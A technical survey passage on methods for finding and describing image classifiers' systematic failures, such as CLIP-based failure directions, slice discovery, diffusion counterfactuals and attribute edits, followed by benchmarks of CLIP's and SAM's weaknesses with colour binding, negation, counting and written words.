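The jay that a classifier mistook for a little blue heron may have been an isolated case. To repair the classifier, a developer needs to know whether it usually fails on jays in wetlands, and which other groups of photographs it often misclassifies. Some methods use CLIP to find such groups and describe them in words. Others use an image generator to produce pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Researchers can test both kinds by training a classifier on deliberately skewed data, which plants a known bias, and counting how often a method finds that bias.

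### Failure directions in CLIP's space

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for what a classifier's mistakes within one class have in common:

1. They run the target model on labelled photographs that it didn't see in training, and mark each prediction as correct or wrong.
2. They embed the same photographs with CLIP and train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the embeddings. This is a simple classifier that places a flat boundary between two groups, here the correct and the wrong predictions.
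3. They take the vector $w$ perpendicular to the boundary as the failure direction. The photographs farthest out on the wrong side should be the hardest for the target model.
4. They compare this direction with a list of captions.

For the last step, let $r$ be CLIP's embedding of a generic caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and $c$ the embedding of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass". The score of the specific caption is

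$$\text{score}(c)=w\cdot\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert}$$

Subtracting $r$ leaves only what the extra words add. If $w$ points towards the correct predictions, the caption with the lowest score describes the failure.

The procedure uses only whether each of the target model's predictions was correct, so it works on any classifier. But it describes the photographs the classifier gets wrong, not necessarily the feature the classifier relies on. Jain and colleagues also tried the target model's own features in place of CLIP's embeddings, with worse results. This could happen if, for example, a classifier had memorised the few older women in its training data and represented other older women quite differently.

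One experiment used a classifier with a planted bias. The classifier sorted faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, into "old" and "young". Most of the old faces in its training data were men, and most of the young ones were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the evaluation images but 89% of those the SVM flagged as likely errors. The captions with the most extreme scores also reflected gender.

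In another test, they used 20 groups of images with five classes in each, and removed many training images of one class per group, such as beavers from the aquatic mammals. The caption for the depleted class ranked first in 80% of the groups and in the top two in 95%. Guessing would give 20% and 40%, since there were only five captions. In a real audit, nobody can supply such a short list that is sure to include the right caption.

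The SVM's accuracy on held-out images rose with the strength of the planted bias, so users can treat low accuracy as a sign that there may be no consistent failure to describe. However, the method finds only one direction per class. If a classifier fails on both white cats and cats in boxes, the caption may fit neither group well.

### Slice discovery

A "slice" is a group of images that share some property, and slice discovery is the search for slices on which a classifier does badly. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, group the images into several slices at once. They assume that each image belongs to one of $k$ slices, and that each slice has its own typical CLIP embedding $z$, true label $y$ and predicted label $\hat y$. The method then fits the slices by maximising

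$$\sum_i\log\sum_{j=1}^{k}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

The term with $z_i$ favours slices of images with similar CLIP embeddings. The terms in square brackets favour slices with the same kind of error, such as goldfinches that the classifier labels as canaries. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the errors. To name a slice, Domino takes the slice's average embedding, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference.

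Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this in 1,235 settings with planted weaknesses, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some slices were rare in the training data, some lacked a feature that usually accompanies the class, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it chose from thousands of phrases, and this is how often the right name or a synonym appeared:

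| Planted weakness | Right name ranked first | Right name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare slice | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Missing companion feature | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

It is less clear that CLIP helps to find the slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared it with BiT, a network that learned from images without captions. When they simulated a classifier's errors, on average 57% of the ten most typical images in the matching slice belonged there with CLIP, 9 points more than with BiT. With classifiers they had trained, CLIP and BiT did equally well. CLIP may therefore help mainly with naming the slices. For slices of images that lacked a companion feature, a baseline that sorted images by true and predicted label did better than Domino's mixture model. If a classifier detects birds by the sky behind them, most of the birds it misses will have no sky behind them,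 so the list of missed birds is already a good slice.

A newer comparison shows how misleading a slice's ten most typical images can be. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, measured what share of those ten images, and of the whole slice, belonged to the planted group. They ran Domino on ordinary classifiers and on concept bottleneck models, and their own method, CB-SLICE, only on the bottleneck models. Each cell gives the figure for the top ten, then for the whole slice.

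| Dataset and planted or known bias | Domino, ordinary classifier | Domino, bottleneck model | CB-SLICE, same bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 53% / 5% | 62% / 24% | 83% / 76% |
| CelebA (hair colour and make-up) | 61% / 49% | 64% / 53% | 84% / 66% |
| MetaShift (cats indoors, dogs outdoors) | 75% / 58% | 86% / 40% | 91% / 86% |
| MNIST-Sum (colour and rarity of digits) | 44% / 14% | 41% / 2% | 100% / 95% |

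On Waterbirds, about half of Domino's top images for an ordinary classifier showed the planted problem, but 95% of the images in the whole slice did not.

CB-SLICE measures how much each concept score affects the prediction. With $\hat c_i$ for the predicted probability of concept $i$, $\hat y$ for the predicted class probabilities, and $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ for the probabilities after setting the concept to absent or present, the effect is

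$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat y_{i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat y_{i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The method keeps the concepts with the largest effect and groups the misclassified images by their scores for those concepts. Its keywords thus come from the computation that produced the error, without CLIP in between.

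The comparison favours CB-SLICE because it groups only misclassified images, which Konforti and colleagues consider a likely reason for its lead, and because its concept labels can include the planted feature, such as the background in Waterbirds. CB-SLICE can't explain an existing ordinary classifier unless someone trains a bottleneck model first.

For a group of women whom the classifier had labelled as men, Domino's keywords included "man", which seems only to restate the error. Another method that relies on a helper model gave "native". On Waterbirds, CB-SLICE traced one group of land birds mistaken for water birds to the concept "medium size", which went with water birds about 94% of the time in the data. The water behind the birds would have been a plausible but incomplete explanation, since the classifier got about 80% of land birds on water right.

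*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) keeps the ordinary classifier but uses more of its internal information than Domino does. It maps the classifier's features into CLIP's space with an aligner like that of Moayeri and colleagues, then subtracts the average for misclassified images of a class from the average for correctly classified ones. It searches a collection of captions or medical reports for the 100 or 200 sentences that best match this difference. GPT-4o reads the sentences and proposes what the classifier may depend on. Because it reads whole sentences, it can propose relations as well as objects. In a synthetic dataset where one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one, it identified the position of the boxes as the shortcut.

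Ghosh and colleagues check a proposal by selecting the images whose aligned features match it poorly and testing whether their error rate is at least 10 points higher than for the whole class. Part of that increase probably comes from how the images are selected, because an image that the classifier missed is likely to have weak features for everything associated with the class, whether or not the classifier relies on what the proposal names. Selecting images using labels from a source other than the classifier's features would remove this problem.

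### Editing a photograph until the prediction changes

Slices require many labelled photographs, but a counterfactual image needs only one, which the method edits until the target model's prediction changes. A tiny pattern of noise, invisible to a person, can also change most classifiers' predictions, so *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model to keep the edits realistic. The method adds noise to the photograph until it is halfway to pure noise, which preserves the rough layout. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, while the method shifts the image slightly towards the new class at each step.

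Let $x_t$ be the noisy image at step $t$, $\tilde x_t$ the diffusion model's estimate of the clean image behind it, and $x^*$ the original photograph. The method draws the next, less noisy image from a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma_t$ around the mean

$$\mu_t'=\mu_t+\Sigma_t\,\lVert\mu_t\rVert\left(C_c\,\frac{g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert}-C_d\,\frac{g_d}{\lVert g_d\rVert}\right)$$

$$g_c=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid\tilde x_t),\qquad g_d=\nabla_{x_t}\lVert x^*-\tilde x_t\rVert_1$$

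- $\mu_t$ is where the diffusion model would go without guidance, and it keeps the picture realistic.
- $g_c$ is the direction that most increases the target model's probability for the new class $y$. The target model looks at the estimated clean image because it never learned to classify noisy ones.
- $g_d$ is the direction that most increases the distance from the original photograph. Subtracting it holds the edit back. The sum of absolute pixel differences favours a few clear changes over many slight ones.
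- $C_c$ and $C_d$ set the strength of the two pulls. Dividing each gradient by its length lets the same values, 0.1 and 0.15, work for different photographs and classifiers.

For ordinary classifiers, this still produced hardly any visible change. Augustin and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, trained to resist small perturbations, whose gradients correspond to visible features. They use its gradient after rotating it to within a set angle of the target model's gradient. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that uses 30°. If the two gradients start at right angles, the resulting step has a component of 0.87 along the target model's gradient and 0.5 along the second classifier's.

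This is a serious problem for faithfulness. The step raises the target model's score, but the target model's gradient alone produced almost no visible change, so the visible part of the edit depends on the second classifier. If that classifier associates goldfinches with yellow feathers and the target model associates them with thistles, the edited photograph may well show yellow feathers. Augustin and colleagues chose a diffusion model that had learned no class labels so that all class-specific features would come from the classifier under study, and adding a second classifier partly defeats that purpose. *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) applies the same technique to eye scans, where a doctor could easily mistake a lesion that came from the second classifier for one that the target model had detected.

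The usual tests can't detect this. Väth and colleagues generated 92,400 edited images for seven classifiers. With the second classifier's help, edits between similar classes, such as cheetah and leopard, produced the desired prediction in 99% of cases for AlexNet, 95% for ConvNeXt, 45% for SimCLR and 0% for a network with random weights. A high rate mostly shows that the optimisation worked, since the update aims to produce the desired prediction.

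They also checked whether other classifiers assigned the edited image to the new class, to separate real changes from invisible noise. This test penalises faithful explanations of biased classifiers. If the target model recognises goldfinches by thistles, a faithful edit adds a thistle and leaves the bird unchanged, so the other classifiers will correctly not classify it as a goldfinch. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) points out that true explanations are rarely available for comparison.

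Newer methods mainly improve the editing. *MaskDiME* (2026) confines its changes to regions chosen using the target model's gradients, which should stop the background from drifting. *FiRe* (2026) warns that a one-step estimate of the clean image can be wrong enough to make the classifier's gradients unstable. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate classifier by building a concept bottleneck into the diffusion model, so that a user can switch a concept on or off. This removes the mismatch between the two models, but the edits then explain the built-in classifier, not one already in use.

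### Edits that start from a word

An edited photograph shows a change but doesn't name it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, begin with a list of words from the user, such as "bangs" and "lipstick". Their generator is StyleGAN, which makes a face or an animal from a list of style values $s$. For each word, CLIP's text encoder gives the difference between "a face with bangs" and "a face", and a map computed beforehand with CLIP converts it into a direction $d_i$ in the style values. The edited image is

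$$\hat x=G\Big(s+\sum_i w_i\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert}\Big)$$

where $G$ is the generator. The method adjusts the strengths $w_i$ to minimise a loss with three terms. One pushes the target model towards a different answer, another preserves the structure of the image, and the third keeps CLIP's judgement of the true label unchanged. Without the third, the easiest way to fool a detector of eyeglasses would be to remove the eyeglasses. Editing one attribute at a time and averaging the change in the target model's output gives a sensitivity score for each word:

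$$h_i=\text{average of }\big|f(x)-f(\hat x_i)\big|$$

Luo and colleagues planted biases by training classifiers on skewed selections from CelebA. For one age classifier, they used 10,000 young faces with bangs, 10,000 older faces without bangs, and only 100 faces for each of the other two combinations. All four skewed classifiers they show were most sensitive to the planted attribute. This is encouraging, but four cases are few, and a 99% correlation is much stronger than most real biases.

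The method assumes that adding bangs changes nothing else. Luo and colleagues tested this by having CLIP score the attributes before and after each edit, and found that the intended attribute changed most. But CLIP also supplied the editing directions. If CLIP associates bangs with youth, the edit may also make the face younger, and CLIP's scores may not show this as a separate change. Luo and colleagues state that they presume CLIP to be free of bias.

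A comparison with another generator, AttGAN, gives better evidence. AttGAN learned its edits from human labels for 15 attributes. With it, the age classifier was again most sensitive to bangs, but less sensitive to the other attributes than it seemed with StyleGAN. Luo and colleagues think that AttGAN separates the attributes better. If so, some of the smaller sensitivities in the original results came from StyleGAN changing several things at once, and a user who acted on them would be correcting biases that the classifier doesn't have.

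They also retrained classifiers on the edited images. The share of new edits from the same generator that an age classifier withstood rose from 20% to 97%, but its accuracy on real photographs barely changed, from 86.1% to 86.3%. The original edits may therefore reveal little about errors that occur in practice.

The user's list limits what the method can find. *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (2024) instead starts by searching for edits that change the target model's answer. It then subtracts CLIP's embedding of the original image from that of the edited image and looks for the words that best match the difference. This can reveal a bias that nobody had thought of, provided that some word on a prepared list of attributes fits it.

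Another approach is to edit the classifier's features instead of the image. Suppose a classifier labels a goldfinch "canary" because "canary" scores 0.6 higher than "goldfinch". Adding one unit of "thistle" to the features would raise the score for "goldfinch" relative to "canary" by 2, and adding one unit of "black wings" would raise it by 0.5. The smallest correction is therefore 0.3 units of "thistle", which suggests that the classifier misclassified the bird because there was no thistle. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) do this in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, with concept directions learned from example images. In classifiers with planted biases, the method could identify the planted correlation from a single misclassified photograph.

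With CLIP, text embeddings can replace the example images, as in the contrastive explanations of Canizales and colleagues, which remove concepts from an embedding until the label changes. Because this method edits an embedding, no image generator can accidentally change the background, but there is also no edited image to inspect.

### Audits of classifiers without a planted bias

Jain and colleagues applied their failure directions to a small classifier trained on a fifth of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. The captions for its hardest images described white cats on grass and black dogs. To check the captions, Jain and colleagues took the test photographs that CLIP placed closest to each one and found that the classifier was less accurate on them. These errors were measured against human class labels. CLIP could be wrong about which photographs show white cats on grass, so Jain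 and colleagues also looked at the images to make sure that they matched the captions.

They then made a test set with a diffusion model that can generate an image directly from a point in CLIP's space. They started at "a photo of a cat" and moved along the failure direction, towards either the hard side or the easy side. The classifier did worst on the hard images and best on the easy ones. The easy images serve as a control. If the classifier had failed only because generated pictures look odd, it should have done badly on the easy images too.

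Their medical audit has firmer confirmation. They examined a classifier that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in the ChestX-ray14 collection. Among X-rays without effusion, those that the SVM flagged as likely errors looked blurrier and darker. This suggested a difference in how the hospital had taken them. Patients who are well enough usually stand with their back to the X-ray source, while the opposite view, called AP, is common for patients who can't stand. The dataset records the view for every image:

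| X-rays without effusion | Share with the AP view |
|---|---|
| All | 38.2% |
| Misclassified by the target model | 55.4% |
| Flagged by the SVM | 59.8% |

The target model misclassified 12.6% of these X-rays. Together with the table, this implies an error rate of about 18% for AP images and 9% for the rest. The finding doesn't depend on CLIP, which produced neither the errors nor the view labels. The reason the classifier does worse on AP images is less certain. It may have learned that patients who can't stand are more likely to have an effusion, as Jain and colleagues suggest, or it may simply do worse on blurry images. Comparing sharp and blurry X-rays within the AP group would help distinguish these explanations.

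Ghosh and colleagues used LADDER to look for a more dangerous shortcut. Classifiers that detect a collapsed lung often rely on the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, and so miss patients who haven't been treated yet. For one such classifier, LADDER retrieved report sentences that repeatedly mentioned chest tubes, and GPT-4o proposed the tubes as a bias. Earlier medical research had already established this shortcut, so the result mainly helps confirm that the method works. On the medical datasets, LADDER's slices were about 50% more precise than those of the earlier methods. LADDER used versions of CLIP trained on chest X-rays and mammograms. It may need these specialized versions, because it can only name a failure like this one correctly if CLIP can distinguish images with a chest tube from images without one.

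Abid and colleagues had clinicians confirm their findings on two medical tasks. Clinicians can judge whether a shortcut makes medical sense, but comparing error counts with and without the feature gives better evidence that the classifier uses it.

### Checking a proposed failure on new photographs

Almost every step in these methods can go wrong because of the helper model. CLIP may group the wrong images or choose the wrong word, and a generator may change more than the user asked. But a proposed failure is a claim about real photographs, so anyone can test it on them. If a method proposes "white cats on grass", a developer can photograph fifty white cats on grass and fifty elsewhere, and count the classifier's errors. This test works whether the idea came from CLIP, a language model or a guess. A wrong proposal wastes some of the developer's time but doesn't leave them with a false belief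 about the classifier.

The check needs enough photographs. With the error rates from the X-ray audit, 18% and 9%, a comparison of 100 images in each group has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points, so the 9-point difference could be chance. With 500 in each group, the standard error is about 2 points and the difference is clear. A method that proposes dozens of failures also needs a stricter threshold, because a few will pass by chance. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers models that detect or outline objects, includes a statistical test of each proposed failure. It uses a vision-language model to select the images that fit the proposal, and that model's errors can affect the test, so people should label at least some of the images.

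The developer should also collect photographs that fit the description beyond those in the original slice. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), an evaluation of slice discovery with human users, found that a description can match most images in a slice even though the classifier does well on other images that match it. The land birds on water are an example. Users also described the same slice differently, and each description needs its own test.

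Confirming that a classifier fails on certain images doesn't show why it fails. It may misclassify white cats on grass because of the white fur, the grass, or the way people photograph cats outdoors. Photographs of black cats on grass and white cats on carpets would separate the effect of the fur from that of the grass. An image generator is most useful here because, if it works as intended, it can change the fur and keep everything else the same.

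Checking proposed failures with new photographs can't reveal the failures that every method missed. Domino missed nearly two thirds of the planted slices, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools may give developers a false sense of security. They recommend continuing to test on accurately labelled, representative data, which also catches failures that can't be described using CLIP.

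## Direct tests of CLIP and SAM, and which of their errors reach an explanation

A developer can test a proposed failure on new photographs, but concept scores and neuron names are rarely tested this way, so it matters how often the helper models are wrong and in what way. Benchmarks of CLIP and SAM measure this without using a target model.

### Attaching a colour to the right object

CLIP was trained to tell apart the captions in a batch, and few of these would have used the same words in a different order. It could therefore do well by detecting red, a wing and a beak, without learning whether the wing or the beak was red.

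Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, tested this with pairs of realistic synthetic images that differ in one respect, such as the colour of a tin. On average, only 8% of the pixels change. Each image has its own caption, and the two captions differ only in the edited phrase. Let $a$ and $d$ be the similarities of the two correct image-caption combinations, and $b$ and $c$ those of the two incorrect ones. A model passes if

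$$\min(a,d)>\max(b,c)$$

Four random numbers would pass one time in six, or 16.7%. The benchmark has 1,776 pairs from 80 scenes. Delisle and Perona ran it on 22 CLIP-type encoders, including the recent SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, and none reached 16.7% overall. The table compares one of OpenAI's original CLIP models with the two highest-scoring encoders.

| What changes between the two images | CLIP (ViT-B/32) | SigLIP 2 (SO400M) | DreamLIP |
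|---|---|---|---|
| The colour of one object | 20.4% | 36.2% | 52.4% |
| One object, replaced by another | 5.9% | 29.7% | 8.3% |
| What someone is doing | 7.9% | 48.8% | 17.5% |
| Two objects exchange colours | 2.2% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
| The number of objects | 1.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| An object is removed | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Two objects exchange positions | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| All 16 kinds of edit | 4.4% | 13.9% | 13.7% |

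SigLIP 2 is much better than the original at recognising objects and actions, but it barely improves on the other weaknesses. DreamLIP does better on swapped colours, probably because it was trained on detailed captions and shorter captions for parts of the same image.

Delisle and Perona conclude from the very low scores on exchanged colours that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong arrangement, but a simpler explanation is that the encoders can't tell the two images apart. The caption that fits one image better would then also fit the other better, and the pair would fail. An encoder that ignored the edit completely would therefore score about 0%, not 16.7%. To show a preference for the wrong arrangement, one would have to find that $a+d$ is usually smaller than $b+c$. Under either explanation, the encoders rarely match the exchanged colours correctly.

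This error can easily reach an explanation. Suppose a bird has a red wing and a black beak. CLIP may give "red beak" a high score because the image contains a beak and something red. The explanation from a concept bottleneck model that uses CLIP's scores would then list "red beak" as a reason for the prediction. CLIP-Dissect could also label a neuron that detects red wings as "red beak" if the concept set includes "red beak" but not "red wing".

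Cropping the image first may help. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) divides the image into a grid and the caption into phrases, and scores the pieces separately. With the same pass rule, this raised CLIP's score from 1.2% to 57.4% on a controlled test of colours, without retraining. CLIP evidently has the colour information but loses it when it compares the whole image with the whole caption. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method to SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, a newer encoder from Meta, and finds that an ordinary grammar parser splits the captions about as well as human annotation. An explanation method could find the beak first and then use CLIP to check whether it is red, although finding the beak would require another model.

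Some multimodal language models do better on these pairs. On a subset of 200 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12% and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13%. These are no longer the newest models. They are also sensitive to the order of the options. When Gemini had to choose the image that fits a caption, it scored 76.5% if the correct image came first and 30% if it came second. It is therefore safer to ask such a model twice, with the order reversed, when asking which of two concepts an image shows.

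### Long phrases and word order

Concept sets written by a language model often contain long phrases, such as "a small bird with a yellow belly, black wings and white wing bars". Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether encoders fail on such phrases because they can't combine the parts or because they don't recognise all of them. They took a caption $c$ with $N$ elements and made $N$ false versions $\tilde c_i$, each with one element changed. They also wrote a short caption $d_i$ for each element and a false version $\tilde d_i$ with the same change. With $s$ for the similarity to the image $I$, the cost of combining the elements is

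$$\Delta=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[s(I,d_i)>s(I,\tilde d_i)\big]-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[s(I,c)>s(I,\tilde c_i)\big]$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first product is 1 only if the model gets every short caption right, and the second only if the full caption beats every false version.

Combining the elements consistently reduced performance, but this explained only part of the failures, even for SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. The models also became less accurate at recognising attributes when the caption contained more of them, and the same was true of objects and relations. Adding elements of a different kind mostly helped. For an explanation, it is therefore probably safer to score "yellow belly" and "black wings" separately than to put both in one phrase. Naming the body part also makes sense, since "belly" gives the model context for "yellow".

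Training has improved the scores on word order. The method in *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) beats CLIP by 21.9% on the word-order part of the ARO benchmark, but by only 5.8% on attributes. The word-order gain may be weak evidence of better vision. Gandhi and colleagues point out that text-only models can exploit differences in wording between the true and false captions in existing benchmarks, and a shuffled caption often reads badly. When Delisle and Perona swapped the positions of two objects in the image as well as in the caption, none of the 14 encoders with detailed results passed more than 1% of the pairs.

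Position matters in medical images, and encoders for X-rays may have the same weakness. If they do, a method that retrieves report sentences, as LADDER does, could report that a classifier fails on the left lung when it fails on the right. CompoSET contains only everyday scenes, so this still needs to be tested on X-rays.

Training a model on deliberately false captions can also make it more sensitive to wording that doesn't matter. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) compares SigLIP with CE-CLIP, which was trained this way. On two attribute tests from SugarCrepe, a benchmark with one true and one false caption per image, CE-CLIP averages 82.9% and SigLIP 79.1%. On the four attribute tests in SugarCrepe++, which adds a second true caption with different wording, CE-CLIP averages 46.2% and SigLIP 60.6%. The two models differ in more than this training, so it may not account for the whole gap.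 Moving to a larger image encoder does not consistently improve accuracy either, according to *ABE-CLIP* (2025).

### Absent things and numbers

A description of a bird may mention a feature the bird lacks, as in "a head without a crest". *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tests whether models can choose the right description of an image from four, some of which contain the word "not". The best of five CLIP models scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing, and larger models and SigLIP did no better.

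On one dataset, CLIP chose the correct description 82% of the time when that description named only things in the image, but 3% of the time when it named only something absent. The second figure is far below chance because some of the wrong options say that a clearly visible object is absent. If the model ignores the "not" in "This image does not include a dog", that sentence matches a photograph of a dog very well.

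Training data are probably part of the reason CLIP handles negation poorly. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7% of the captions used to train such models contain a negation. Further training on millions of captions with negations raised CLIP's accuracy on COCO photographs from 39.2% to only 54.4%. In CompoSET, the best of the 14 encoders passes only 2.9% of the pairs in which one caption says that an object is missing.

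"A head without a crest" can therefore get a high score on a bird with a large crest. It is safer to score "crest" and treat a low value as absence.

Negation is especially common in medical reports. In the same 2025 study, two medical models were tested on identifying which of two conditions a chest X-ray showed, and then on whether a single condition was present or absent. BioMedCLIP performed 15.8% worse on the second task, and CONCH 33.2% worse, though CONCH was built for microscope images of tissue rather than chest X-rays. If LADDER used a model with this weakness, it could retrieve "no chest tube" for X-rays that show a tube. GPT-4o would interpret the sentence correctly and might therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the X-rays.

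Counting is another old weakness that newer encoders haven't fixed. SigLIP 2 scores 5.3% in the table above. Scoring parts of the image separately lowered CLIP's score for quantities on the controlled test from 3.5% to 2.1%, perhaps because a grid can cut through a group of objects. If one species has one wing bar and another has two, CLIP's scores for "one wing bar" and "two wing bars" do little to explain how a classifier distinguishes the species. Counting the masks that SAM 3 returns for "wing bar" may work better, if it finds each bar separately.

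### Words written in the image

CLIP responds to written words as well as to objects, and a label stuck on an object can override what the object looks like. *SCAM* (2025) compares accuracy on photographs with and without a misleading word in them:

| Model | Without the word | With the word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), OpenAI's training data | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14), the public LAION-2B data | 99.1% | 62.5% |
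| SigLIP (ViT-L/16, 384 pixels) | 99.7% | 87.3% |

Newer models have clearly reduced this error, and it can also be reduced in an existing model. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) located the parts of CLIP that process writing. They looked for attention heads, small units that each collect certain information from across the image, whose features respond to images that have little in common except text. They also pasted text into images and measured how much the pasted patches contributed to each head's features. Reducing the influence of image patches in the selected heads improved accuracy on objects with written labels on them by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 1%. A refined version intervenes only when a head's output is unusually strong, which makes that loss in accuracy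 even smaller.

If a photograph of a goldfinch has "canary" printed in a corner, CLIP may propose "canary" as a concept, even though an ordinary classifier trained without captions has probably not learned to read. CLIP could likewise name a neuron after similar signs that happen to appear in its top images.

*TikZero* (2025) shows such an error changing the result of a comparison between programs that draw scientific figures. It scored the figures by their CLIP similarity to the requested caption. One system had a clear lead and also tended to copy words from the caption into the figure. The lead disappeared after the researchers replaced each letter in the figures with another. Researchers have also used CLIP similarity to judge explanations, as in the main test of TEXTER, so it would be sensible to remove visible text before computing such scores.

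### Segments without a fixed meaning

The original SAM takes no text prompts, so it can't misinterpret a phrase, but a click on a shirt may still return a mask of the whole person. A saliency map built on that mask can't show that a classifier relied on the shirt.

SAM can also fail to outline something that matters. Its developers acknowledged in 2023 that it sometimes misses fine structures. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists separate projects on applying SAM to medical images, camouflaged objects, and mirrors and transparent objects, all of which can have faint or misleading edges. This kind of error affected the explanation of the hermit crab on sand, where LIME had nothing to rank. In an X-ray, SAM might merge a thin chest tube with the lung around it. If the classifier had responded to the tube, the saliency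 map would highlight a large part of the lung, and a doctor would probably assume that the classifier had responded to the disease.

Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 improves on SAM 2 at segmenting an object that a user clicks on. But some of the ambiguity about what counts as one object comes from how they labelled the data, because annotators could draw one mask around several small objects that were hard to separate. If SAM 3 has learned to do the same with a cluster of thistle heads, a saliency map built from its masks can't show which heads mattered.

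### Does SAM 3 understand the phrase?

A method that prompts SAM 3 with a phrase assumes that a mask means what the phrase describes is in the image. *From Pixels to Concepts* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,146 edited images, in which an image generator changed an object's surface, surroundings or material but kept its outline. Each image has a correct phrase and a misleading one. The figures show how often a system returned a mask for the misleading phrase, so lower is better.

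| Edit | Example, with misleading phrase | SAM 3 | OWLv2 with SAM | Grounded SAM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | A suitcase with giraffe markings, "giraffe" | 10.3% | 7.0% | 90.5% |
| Surroundings | A teddy bear in snow, "polar bear" | 7.9% | 25.5% | 98.1% |
| Material | A cloud shaped like an aeroplane, "real airplane" | 66.3% | 62.7% | 99.3% |

SAM 3 is far more reliable than Grounded SAM 2, a pipeline that combines a detector, such as Grounding DINO, with SAM 2. Snowy backgrounds rarely misled SAM 3, even though Carion and colleagues designed it to use context from the entire image when estimating whether a concept is present.

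The pipeline's masks for the correct phrases were almost as good as SAM 3's, so a neat outline is no evidence that the phrase is right. This is a problem for explanations that use a detector's boxes to show where each concept is. If a user asks for "thistle" and the image contains a similar plant, the detector will probably draw a box around it, and the user will take the box as confirmation that it is a thistle.

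The images are deliberately difficult, and human reviewers kept only 4.4% of the edits that the generator produced, so error rates on ordinary photographs should be lower. Some of the failures on materials may also come from words such as "real" and "living", which are unusual in phrases for a segmenter. But unusual words can't explain all of these failures. In 37.8% of the material cases, SAM 3 failed to find the object when given the correct phrase but outlined it when given the misleading one, so it seems to rely mainly on shape.

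Liang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, a multimodal language model, check SAM 3's results. With this check, the error rate fell from 66.3% to 29.2% on materials but rose from 7.9% to 12.0% on surroundings.

CLIP's reliance on background is harder to judge from these benchmarks. In CompoSET, CLIP's embeddings of an image before and after an edit have an average cosine similarity of 0.986, compared with 0.609 for two unrelated scenes. The embedding seems to depend mostly on the scene as a whole, which fits with CLIP-Dissect naming neurons "bedroom" or "restaurants", although a high similarity is expected when most edits change only a small part of the image. A better test would keep the object and replace the background, as Liang and colleagues did for segmenters.

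### Errors that the target and the helper share

Suppose a classifier mistakes wooden decoys for ducks because it relies on shape, and a researcher uses SAM 3 to outline "living duck" in the classifier's training images. If SAM 3 also relies on shape, it will outline the decoys, and the explanation will look correct.

A shared background cue could cause the same problem. In an invented example, the classifier recognises goldfinches by thistles, and CLIP's score for "yellow belly" also rises when a thistle is present, because yellow bellies and thistles often appear together on the web.

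| Photograph | Classifier's score for "goldfinch" | CLIP's similarity to "yellow belly" |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly, thistle | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Grey belly, thistle | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| Yellow belly, no thistle | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Grey belly, no thistle | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The two models rank the photographs in the same order, so a method that compares their outputs will identify the yellow belly as the feature the classifier relies on. Anyone who recorded the colour of each belly would immediately see that the classifier's score varies with the thistle instead.

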